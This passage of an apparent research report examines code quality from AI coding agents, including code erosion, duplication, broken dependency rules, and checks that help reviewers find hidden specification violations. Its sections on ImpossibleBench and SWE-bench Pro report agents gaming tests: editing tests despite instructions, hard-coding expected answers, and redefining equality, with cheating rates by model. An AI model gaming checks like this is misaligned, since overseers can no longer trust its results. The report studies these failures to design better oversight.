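| Change in verbosity per step | +0.014 | +0.002 |

A step is one checkpoint for the agents and the interval between two sampled commits for the projects. The figures for the projects' steps are medians.

The comparison between agents and people is uneven. The agents wrote small new programs, where one added feature can change the averages a lot, while most of a large project stays the same from one commit to the next. But two sampled commits may be months apart, so a step in a project's history can contain far more work than a checkpoint. The sample also consists of maintained projects, and people may have abandoned messier ones. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the difference, because projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity.

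The instructions may matter most. The standard prompt told agents that they only needed to implement the specification. When a different prompt asked GPT-5.5 for clean code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the projects' average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The difference in average quality is therefore partly due to the instructions. The faster decline of the agents' code is stronger evidence of a weakness in how they extend code, but confirming it would require having people extend the same programs from the same specifications.

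### Instructions and feedback

The clean-code prompt told agents to avoid habits such as writing very large functions, needless checks and trivial wrappers. Across three GPT models, it reduced average erosion by 34% to 58% and average verbosity by 28% to 36%. It seems to have reduced duplication too. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists two GPT-5.4 runs with 7.4% and 4.7% cloned lines, and their other scores match those for the standard and clean-code prompts, respectively. But the prompt mostly improved the initial code, which then declined at about the same rate as with the standard prompt. Only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. The clean-code prompt also lowered the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test so far, by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

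Repeatedly asking models to tidy up code may not help much either. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), only 7% to 21% of the changes that models made to a set of algorithm programs were recognised restructuring operations, such as moving or renaming a function. On a set of object-oriented homework programs, GPT-5.5 extracted code into new functions over 200 times as often as it merged functions back together. Extracting code removes duplication when two copies become one shared function, but otherwise it adds functions that an agent could overlook in a later session.

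Feedback while the agent works is more effective, at least against complexity. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this on 35 SlopCodeBench problems with four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Whenever the agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. When the agent received only a general reminder, without measurements, final erosion ranged from 0.05 to 0.70, depending on the model.

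Much of this improvement came from splitting functions into smaller ones. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21%. The feedback had no detectable effect on correctness, though a small loss can't be ruled out when the tool also reported gaps in test coverage.

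Verbosity improved for the same three models, but the feedback messages contained no information about duplicates. Including the name of the existing function most similar to each new one would test more directly whether feedback reduces duplication.

### Stronger models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard had results for several stronger models by late November 2026. In the table, a checkpoint counts as passed only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one:

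| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 20.3% |
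| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | 2.5% |

Most of the newer models write fewer clones, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for human-maintained projects. Complexity has improved less, and the code from all of these models is still more eroded than the code in those projects. GPT-6 Sol's share of cloned code is eight times as high at extra-high effort as at medium, so results can vary widely between runs of the same model.

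The leaderboard lists 76% to 93% of lines as matching wasteful patterns, which is impossible if verbosity includes all those lines. It also averages scores over all checkpoints, so a model with a low score could still be writing worse code at each checkpoint than at the one before.

Fewer cloned lines don't necessarily mean fewer reimplemented functions either, because SlopCodeBench counts structural duplicates and can miss Type-4 clones, which do the same thing with different code. RepoReuse is better suited to finding those, but Ma and colleagues did not test any Claude or GPT-6 model.

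## Do agents break decoupled designs more than people?

Nobody has yet shown that agents break the rules of a decoupled design more often than people do. Java projects that adopted agents had no detectable rise in architectural smells, but smells are a weak measure of whether code follows its intended architecture. Agents often break explicit design rules in benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't test people on the same tasks. The most direct comparison found a higher rate of violations in agents' commits, but it depends on only 14 commits.

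### Smells in Java projects that adopted agents

Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 Java projects that adopted an agent with 77 similar projects that did not. They followed each project for 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after, and ran Arcan on one version per month. This gave 1,811 usable snapshots. Their difference-in-differences estimates are:

| Outcome | Change after adoption | 95% interval | p |
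|---|---|---|---|
| Number of smells | +1.1% | −8% to +11% | 0.82 |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | +4% to +22% | 0.003 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | −11% to −2% | 0.004 |

The fall in density comes from the growth in code, so it is not an improvement in architecture. (The percentages don't multiply out exactly because the study adds one to each outcome before taking its logarithm.)

The result is evidence against the idea that agents quickly tangle a program's packages together. The number of packages grew by 9.7%, but cycles and hubs did not clearly become more common. For several reasons, though, this does not prove that agents are harmless to a program's design.

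Six months is a short time for a program's structure to decay. Smell density was 5.5% lower in the first month after adoption and 9.5% lower in the sixth, so the effect was still changing when the study ended. Smell density could rise later, as people and agents build on the new code.

The projects were also mature, averaging more than six years old. An agent that joins such a project can follow the existing package structure, but agents are now most common in new projects, where they may have to invent one.

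Sixteen of the 90 original adopters and 13 of the 90 controls dropped out of the analysis, mostly because Arcan failed on them, often by running out of memory. The losses were concentrated among the largest projects. Larsen and Moghaddam calculated how far these uneven losses could have distorted the fall in density, and their bounds run from −9.9% to −2.3%. The confidence interval around −2.3% includes zero, so under the worst assumptions even the fall in density could be due to chance.

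The study's most important limitation is that it does not measure whether code follows its intended design. An import like the one in the lending library's `reminders.py` creates none of the four smells, so agents could have added many such imports without changing the counts. 57% of the cycles were between classes rather than packages, and a cycle between two classes in the same package may not break any rule the designers cared about.

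One type of smell may have increased, as the number of unstable dependencies rose by 5.8% (p = 0.032). But Larsen and Moghaddam tested four types of smell, and if adoption affected none of them, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value this low about 12% of the time. They used Holm's correction, which multiplies the lowest of four p-values by four, giving 0.128. The increase is therefore not statistically significant at the 5% level, though it is a reason to check other projects.

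Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that their results do not support stronger architectural safeguards in the short term. This conclusion is reasonable for safeguards against smells, but it has little bearing on whether a team should check its own dependency rules, since the study did not measure violations of such rules.

### Rules stated in the prompt

Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, tested whether three models follow explicit design rules by asking them to write a small book-lending service. The prompt required a hexagonal architecture, in which the business rules (the domain code) reach databases and other outside systems only through interfaces, so domain code must not import database code. The prompt also stated that the domain code was too slow and required a cache. A model could meet both requirements by defining an interface for the cache,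 but importing a database or caching library directly into the domain code would be easier.

| Model | Runs with a flagged import | Average logical lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 5 | 242 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 of 5 | 225 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 5 | 91 |

Claude's only violation was importing `time`, a module in Python's standard library. The prompt banned external libraries, and `time` is not one, so this arguably broke no rule. Llama 3's violations were more serious. In one run, for example, its `Book` class imported the database code directly.

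Five runs per model are too few to estimate a violation rate. A model that broke the rule a third of the time would produce five clean runs 13% of the time. Llama 3 8B is far smaller than the other two models, as Slater acknowledges, so the pilot can't establish that models with public weights are worse at following rules. The models also wrote each service in a single response, without a repository to explore or tests to run. The pilot suggests that strong models from late 2025 could follow a simple dependency rule when the prompt stated it, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in practice.

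Stronger models may still write more tightly coupled code. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) found that more capable models produced more bloated and coupled programs, and that detailed prompts did not prevent this. The two results are compatible because a program can obey a rule against one kind of import and still have too many connections among the parts that are allowed to use one another.

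*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested whether design rules make it harder for agents to write working code. The agents had to build the server for a blogging site, always with the same 19 operations. Some tasks left the design open, while others required four layers with dependencies in one direction, a particular database, or an object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables). The researchers ran the same behavioural tests on every version and used a separate program to check the imports. Among the configurations that did reasonably well without constraints, the share of test assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all the constraints applied.

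Layering accounts for only part of that drop. For three of the models, the results include tasks that add the layers and nothing else:

| Model and harness | Open design | Layers only | Layers, database and mapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 78.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 48.0% |

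Layering alone lowered the score by an average of about 10 points, compared with 27 for all three constraints together. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, and the effect of layering ranged from a small gain to a loss of 29 points. Database code was the leading source of errors in the wider study.

These scores measure whether the programs worked, not how often agents broke the layering. They are relevant because an agent that can't satisfy both the tests and the design has to give up one, and in most projects only the tests produce an error message. Dente and colleagues compared agents under different constraints but didn't test human programmers, so the drop could be larger or smaller for people.

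### Design rules in existing projects

In an existing project, an agent may have to follow rules that nobody has put in its prompt. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such rules from code review discussions in six open-source projects, including the web framework Django. Their benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, links 1,787 design constraints to 495 issues for agents to fix. Some constraints are structural, such as reusing existing functions, and others cover matters such as error handling. In one Django issue, the code had to catch only one specific error when locking a file, but the agent's patch caught a much broader class of errors.

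The agents first fixed the issues without seeing the constraints. Three language models then voted on whether each constraint was satisfied, violated or not applicable for each patch. Around 40% of each agent's patches violated at least one constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints, which supports the view that tests are poor at catching bad structure.

Yu and colleagues report that at most 50% of any agent's patches were fully in line with the design. This somewhat understates compliance, because the rest include patches to which no design constraint applied. Among patches with at least one applicable constraint, 43% to 57% met every applicable constraint, depending on the agent. These figures are uncertain, since the verdicts of the models that judged the patches matched those of human experts in only 81% of a checked sample. The agents used models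 such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

The benchmark has no score for human developers. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches the projects' developers had approved also broke relevant constraints, but they did not report how many. Even that count would be an unfair baseline for agents. Some constraints come from the review of the change that fixed the issue, so the developer's final patch reflects advice the agent never received. Comparing the agent's patch with the developer's first draft would be fairer.

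*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a later benchmark that covers project norms in general. In one example, an agent's patch for Jinja, a Python library, passed 171 functional checks but left out a changelog entry that the project requires. The omission is easy to fix, but it is another example of a requirement that the tests did not cover.

*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compares models with people on general design quality, but not on dependency rules. The task was a postgraduate assignment to program the board game Kalah in Java. The comparison covers 93 student projects from 2021, 57 from 2024, when AI assistants were widely available, and several hundred by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Every project in the comparison passed the same 19 tests.

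The models' projects had fewer classes and less total coupling, but they concentrated more of the code in one class. In a typical project by a model, the largest class contained 41% to 52% of the code, compared with 31% for the 2021 students and 40% for the 2024 students. The board's "houses", the pits from which players take their seeds, had their own class in 78% of the 2021 projects but in at most 19% of any model's projects.

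Low total coupling can therefore be a sign that a program has too few parts. A program with a single class has no dependencies between classes, but that doesn't make its design decoupled. The results may not extend to larger programs, since a simple structure can be a sensible choice for a small game. They also come from models that wrote whole programs from scratch, so they are weak evidence about how agents treat an existing design.

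### Context files and the code they describe

Ghimire and Damian also checked how well context files describe the layout of the code, because an agent can't rely on a wrong description. They examined 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects. Their program could not find 5.3% of these paths, but many were examples or other text that didn't describe the repository. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files, which are written mainly for people.

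Developers or agents also seem to keep the files up to date. By the end of the study, they had corrected or removed 61% of the path mentions that became outdated when code moved, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. But the study followed a typical file for only 67 days, so more paths may become outdated later.

Dependency rules fit the code less well. Of the rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One Go project told agents not to import the package `encoding/json` in business code, which already contained 107 such imports. People probably wrote most of the broken rules, since 24 of the 33 came from commits with no trace of an agent.

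If such a rule is a goal, an agent that follows it may still write better new code. But the agent reads the rule in the file and sees many examples of the opposite in the code. A new employee could ask a colleague which to follow. Ghimire and Damian suggest marking these rules as goals and listing the current exceptions in the file.

### New violations by agents and by people

Ghimire and Damian also compared how often agents and people broke these rules. They looked at 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule after somebody had written the rule down:

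| | Commits with a trace of an agent | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Confirmed new violations | 5 | 9 |
| Rate | 0.29% | 0.16% |

Agents' rate of violations was about 1.8 times as high as people's. One agent-assisted commit imported a user-interface toolkit into a layer that was supposed to work without it. When Ghimire and Damian compared the two groups within each project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with agents being slightly better than people or much worse. They estimate that a reliable answer would take about 54,000 commits.

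The comparison could overstate or understate the difference between agents and people. It does not adjust for commit size, and agents' commits tend to be larger, which gives them more chances to break a rule. But hidden agent use among the "other" commits would make the difference look smaller. Many of the commits had presumably been through review, so the rates describe the violations that remained in the project, not how often agents broke a rule in a first draft.

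The rates are low for both groups. An agent that reads "never import storage code here" at the start of each session may well follow that rule most of the time. This is consistent with the high violation rates in SWE-SHIELD, where agents had to infer the constraints from the code and many constraints were harder to apply than a ban on one import.

Agents also seemed to repair fewer violations. Only 2 of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports had a trace of an agent, although about 7 would be expected if agents and people made repairs at the same rate. This may just be because maintainers do the clean-up themselves.

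### One feature in CCMenu

These counts show little about how an agent makes a design choice, but *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes several such choices in detail. Doernenburg used agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automated builds have succeeded. CCMenu already supported GitHub, a similar service.

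CCMenu can contact these services with or without an access token, so most of its GitHub functions treat the token as optional. In the Swift language, a question mark after the type marks an optional value. Doernenburg asked the agent to base the GitLab code on the GitHub files, but its new functions made the token compulsory. The compiler reported an error when the agent later wrote code that called one of these functions without a definite token. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the call instead of the function:

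```swift
// The agent's function: a token is compulsory
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String)

// The agent's fix: send empty text if there is no token
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// The better fix: make the token optional
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?)
```

The agent's fix compiles and mostly works, but the GitLab code now uses an empty string to mean "no token", while the GitHub code uses a Swift optional. Every caller of the function also has to know this convention. A better fix adds one question mark to make the token optional and doesn't change the callers.

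Agents made other poor choices. One proposed a cache that the program did not need. It also rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of calling the existing functions, and the copies often left out a feature that lets developers redirect requests during testing. This is the same fault as the lending library's `late_charge`, except that these copies had already lost some of the original's behaviour.

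Missing information probably doesn't explain the token mistake, because the agent had a correct example in the GitHub files. A focus on the immediate error better explains the fix, though Doernenburg's request encouraged that focus by supplying only the error message, and a hurried programmer might have done the same as the agent.

Doernenburg calls the account an anecdote, and it doesn't compare the agent with people. The token mistake came from the Windsurf editor with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Doernenburg later repeated the work using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and found the code better but still not high quality. Both models are now well behind the best available.

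### Why agents might break a design

A common explanation is that agents solve the immediate problem without considering the whole program. In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini, Facchini and Ferrario (2026) use the term "agentic entropy" for the gradual divergence from the intended architecture as an agent makes many changes that each work locally. They add that people who rely on agents may lose their understanding of the program and so become worse at noticing the divergence.

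Casserini and colleagues illustrate their argument with an invented but plausible example of a web application in which all database queries must go through one layer. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue with a cache, and the agent fills the cache by querying the database directly from another layer. The tests pass and the catalogue gets faster. The paper contains no measurements. In Slater's pilot, GPT-5.1 was given a similar demand for a cache and kept the domain code clean in all five runs.

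*ContextCov* (2026) also attributes layering violations to a focus on the local task, as when an agent puts a general-purpose function in the folder of the code that first needs it. None of these papers tests this explanation by varying how much of a program the agent sees. Larsen and Moghaddam's results count somewhat against a strong version of the explanation, because agents that ignored the connections between packages would probably have created more cycles and hubs.

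Missing design knowledge is a better-tested explanation. Yu and colleagues showed agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may come from the second attempt itself, since no agents revised their patches without seeing the constraints. Most violations remained, so these agents probably had more trouble applying the constraints than finding them. In one case, the constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing code for finding minimum and maximum values. The revised patch used that code in some places but its own version in others. Most models also passed fewer tests after the revision.

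Telling agents which line breaks which rule seems to help much more than giving them a list of rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired violations of project rules with and without findings from an external checker that located each problem. The findings raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points, counting only repairs that compiled. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

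Agents may also imitate flaws that are already in the code. Lopopolo saw this at OpenAI, where Codex copied poor patterns along with good ones. Slater similarly suggests that models learn bad habits from the many public programs that import database code wherever it is convenient. The pilot can't test Slater's explanation because it did not vary the models' training data, and GPT-5.1 presumably also learned from a great deal of such code.

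Researchers could fairly easily test whether agents imitate violations already in a project. They could take a project that follows its dependency rules, plant different numbers of violations in copies of it, and ask an agent to add the same feature to each copy. Ghimire and Damian propose a similar experiment on whether agents follow a written rule or the code that contradicts it. If agents follow the code, each old violation will make new ones more likely, and it would be worth removing the old ones before giving an agent more work.

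## Using duplication and dependency checks to find hidden specification violations

A hidden specification violation occurs when an agent breaks a requirement its principal stated or plainly implied, and the available tests do not detect it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for. The lending library's second fee function and forbidden import are examples.

A hidden violation isn't always a bug. `late_charge` returns the correct fee for every loan, so the program works until somebody changes the rate. If the agent had charged 26 cents a day instead of 25, that would have been a bug, but it would have been a hidden violation only if no test checked the amount.

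The breach also has to concern a requirement, not just a reviewer's taste. A reviewer may prefer the name `fee_owed` to `late_charge`, but the library never asked for it. People can disagree about what is "plainly implied", but one rough test is whether the project's owner would have insisted on the requirement if someone had raised it before the work began.

An agent can commit a hidden violation without deceiving anyone, because it may not know about the requirement. Intent is hard to judge even with a full record of the agent's work. In one task from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django's MySQL code use the `database` setting instead of the outdated `db`. The researchers had altered a test to expect `db` to take priority when both were present. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. The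 researchers could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, but the code contradicts the task either way.

### Passing tests without meeting the requirements

In RepoReuse, pass rates barely moved while duplicates accumulated. Other researchers have compared test results with a project's requirements more directly.

The research organisation METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that the projects could have merged without changes. It estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four. The original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch.

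One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji. The maintainer's version calls `numGraphemeClusters` to count the characters. The agent instead wrote a function that lists every boundary between characters, and calculated the count from that list. A test that checks only the output can't distinguish the two versions.

METR (2026) made a larger comparison using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that scores solutions by running tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated 68% as a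 perfect score, and a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests.

Not all of these rejections reveal hidden violations. The maintainers' reasons included failure to solve the issue, broken code elsewhere and poor code quality. The first two clearly breach what the project wanted, but poor quality could mean either a breach of the project's standards or code that one maintainer found wordy. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after review, so METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

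FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, covers newer models. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and specified what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. On a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). Cognition lists reusing existing abstractions among the unstated constraints that agents often have to infer.

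These scores suggest that the best models of late 2026 often miss things that a maintainer wants, at least on hard problems like those chosen for the benchmark. The scores don't measure the share of solutions that maintainers would merge, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

ImpossibleBench measures how often agents satisfy a test by breaking the specification. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three. The instructions told agents to report faulty tests and not to work around them, so any pass is a violation.

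GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected value. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that one value counted as equal to any text.

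The agents' instructions made a large difference. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%.

Some of the altered tests had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent that repaired such a file could have appeared to be cheating. But even if GPT-5 passed all 54, its pass rate on the other tasks would still have been about 72%.

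Rates for newer models vary enormously. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, that models appeared to pass, and looked for passes they had not earned:

| Model | Apparent passes | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
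| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

On MCP Atlas, a different benchmark, the rate was below 1% for all four models examined, including both Fable models. A violation rate from one model and one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other models or tasks. *CheatBench* (2026) tested current frontier agents on ten kinds of work, including software engineering, and found that they still often cheat. Its software figures count a task if any recorded attempt involved cheating, so they overstate the rate per attempt.

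### Erosion as the violation and erosion as a symptom

Duplication or a forbidden dependency can itself be the hidden violation. If the library requires every fee to come from `overdue_fee`, `late_charge` breaks that requirement, and a tool only has to recognise `late_charge` as a duplicate to find the violation. If domain code must not import storage, the tool only has to find the import. Both checks depend on an accurate detector and an up-to-date rule.

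Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ program. The task was to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Using the helper for the whole warning was one of the task's blockers.

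A more ambitious claim is that erosion is a symptom of other violations. Suppose the library also has a rule that reminder emails must not list a borrower's past loans. An agent that didn't read enough of the repository to find `overdue_fee` might also have missed the privacy rule. A reviewer who follows up the clone report could then find a privacy breach that no clone detector could detect.

Clones and forbidden dependencies are useful symptoms of hidden specification violations only if changes that add them break other requirements more often than similar changes that don't. In particular, the changes compared should be similar in size, because a large change has more room for clones and for every other kind of fault. If size explained the whole correlation, a reviewer could get the same information by counting the changed lines.

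Neither the clone studies nor the studies of broken requirements measured this correlation. Huang and colleagues and Uchoa and colleagues looked for duplication in agents' pull requests, but did not check whether the same pull requests broke unrelated requirements. METR recorded why maintainers rejected patches, but did not run a clone detector on those patches. Researchers could get a first estimate from Yu and colleagues' data by checking whether patches that broke a reuse constraint were more likely to break other constraints, such as those on error handling.

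There are some hints in both directions. Finding the duplicated web-address code in Doernenburg's project would have led a reviewer to the testing feature that the copies often lacked. Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes an internal dashboard that agents rebuilt from scratch. A model that reviewed the finished program found three nearly identical files for handling requests. It also found authentication code in a module that was only supposed to connect other modules, where a programmer could easily overlook it. The program had both kinds of fault, but Böckeler doesn't say whether they came from the same changes.

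METR's 2025 review counts against the idea that an agent careless in one respect is careless in all of them. METR listed the problems in each of the 15 pull requests:

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
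| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core functionality were about as common in the runs that passed as in those that failed. Only four runs passed, so this is weak evidence.

A duplicate doesn't always mean that an agent overlooked part of the repository. In RepoReuse, agents often rewrote functions whose code they had just read. Many serious violations also involve no duplication. For example, code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer may need only one extra `if` statement, which neither a clone detector nor an import check would flag.

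### Twenty violations in a thousand changes

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a hidden violation. A check flags 60% of the changes with a violation and 10% of the clean ones:

20 × 0.60 = 12 real violations
980 × 0.10 = 98 false alarms

The check flags 110 changes, and only 12 of them (11%) contain a violation. Another eight violations are among the 890 changes it doesn't flag.

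A detection rate of 60% is plausible for a difficult task. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to read agents' work on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4 recognised 57% to 65% of the violations and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 42% to 50%.

Of the 110 flagged changes, 11% contained violations. A reviewer who picked 110 changes at random would expect to find about two violations, so the check makes reviewing more than five times as productive. If a close inspection takes ten minutes, reviewing the flagged changes takes about 18 hours, or an hour and a half per violation found, compared with over eight hours per violation for random inspection. Spending an hour and a half per violation may be worthwhile for a bank, but not for the owner of a small script.

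Combining two checks can find more violations or increase the share of flags that are real, but usually not both. The table assumes that the two checks have the same error rates as before and that their errors are independent. It also includes a check that flags only new copies of functions that existed before the change. We invented the rates for this check, which flags 50% of changes with violations and 2% of clean ones.

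| Rule for flagging a change | Changes flagged | Real violations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| Either of two checks | 203 | 17 | 8% |
| Both checks | 17 | 7 | 42% |
| New copies of existing functions only | 30 | 10 | 34% |

Requiring both checks to agree works well only if they make different mistakes. Two clone detectors may both wrongly flag the same repetitive tests. If half of the clean changes that set off one check also set off the other, requiring both would leave 49 false alarms instead of about ten, and only 13% of the flagged changes would contain real violations. An import check and a clone detector are probably a better pair than two clone detectors, though a violation may then set off only one of them.

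Restricting the check to new copies of existing functions removes several sources of false alarms. The tool would ignore clones that were already in the repository, functions that the agent had only moved, and sets of similar functions that the agent wrote together. The last group can include real problems, which the restricted check would miss. It would still flag `late_charge` if the detector could match it to `overdue_fee`.

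The results also depend heavily on how common violations are. Ghimire and Damian found about 2 new dependency breaches per 1,000 commits. At that rate, the example check would flag 101 changes to find one violation. At the 40% rate in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 240 of the 300 changes it would flag would contain a violation.

Exact rules avoid most of this problem. The library's import test should almost never flag a clean change, so even a very rare breach would stand out. Clone detection requires much more judgement, and using it to predict other kinds of violation requires even more.

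### Ranking changes for review

An oversight signal is a measurement a reviewer uses to choose which of an agent's changes to inspect more closely. It doesn't have to be right most of the time, because the reviewer makes the decision. A reviewer with 110 flags and time for 30 inspections could start with the changes that add the closest copies or that also import a forbidden package.

The report should include the evidence behind each flag. For the library, it might show `late_charge` next to the function it resembles, `overdue_fee` in `domain/fees.py`. The reviewer could then dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two. The comparison also shows code that the diff leaves out, which could help if Huang and colleagues are right that reviewers tend to overlook redundancy in agents' code.

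Böckeler suggests using the dependency graph in a similar way, by giving more attention to changes in files with ten or more callers. Böckeler was less impressed by the raw coupling data for finding faults. A model given only these data flagged a module that Böckeler had added on purpose to connect the others, and a data format that the two halves of the program shared by design. A model that could also read the code recognised that these modules had a purpose.

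The exceptions an agent makes to these checks can also be worth reviewing. Böckeler let the agent suppress a warning or slightly raise a limit when it judged a fix unnecessary, and found the resulting list of exceptions a good starting point for code review.

### Blocking new breaches

A team can also require every change to pass a check before it is merged. The example clone check is badly suited to this because it would block 98 clean changes along with the 12 that contain violations. An exact dependency rule is much better suited.

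Many projects already break their own rules, so a compulsory check should reject only new breaches. Suppose the library has an old file, `domain/reports.py`, that already imports storage. The test could use the `imported_packages` function from the library's earlier import test:

```python
KNOWN = {("domain/reports.py", "storage")}   # older than the rule

def test_no_new_breaches():
    found = {(str(path), name)
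             for path in Path("domain").rglob("*.py")
             for name in imported_packages(path)
             if name == "storage"}
    assert found <= KNOWN, found - KNOWN
```

The test passes until the agent adds the import to `reminders.py`, then fails with an error naming that file. It does not detect a second storage import in `reports.py`, because that file is already on the list.

An agent could also make the test pass by adding `reminders.py` to `KNOWN`. Some agents in ImpossibleBench edited tests even after being told not to. To guard against this, the team can keep the rules and the list of exceptions where the agent can read but not change them, and have a person approve new exceptions. In ImpossibleBench, making tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks, although agents could still write code that recognised a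 test.

Agents can also get around a rule by accident. Böckeler's agent sometimes created folders that the dependency rules did not cover, so Böckeler added a rule that every new file must go in an existing folder. That rule would also stop the library's agent from hiding a database query in a new package called `helpers`.

### Returning the results to the agent

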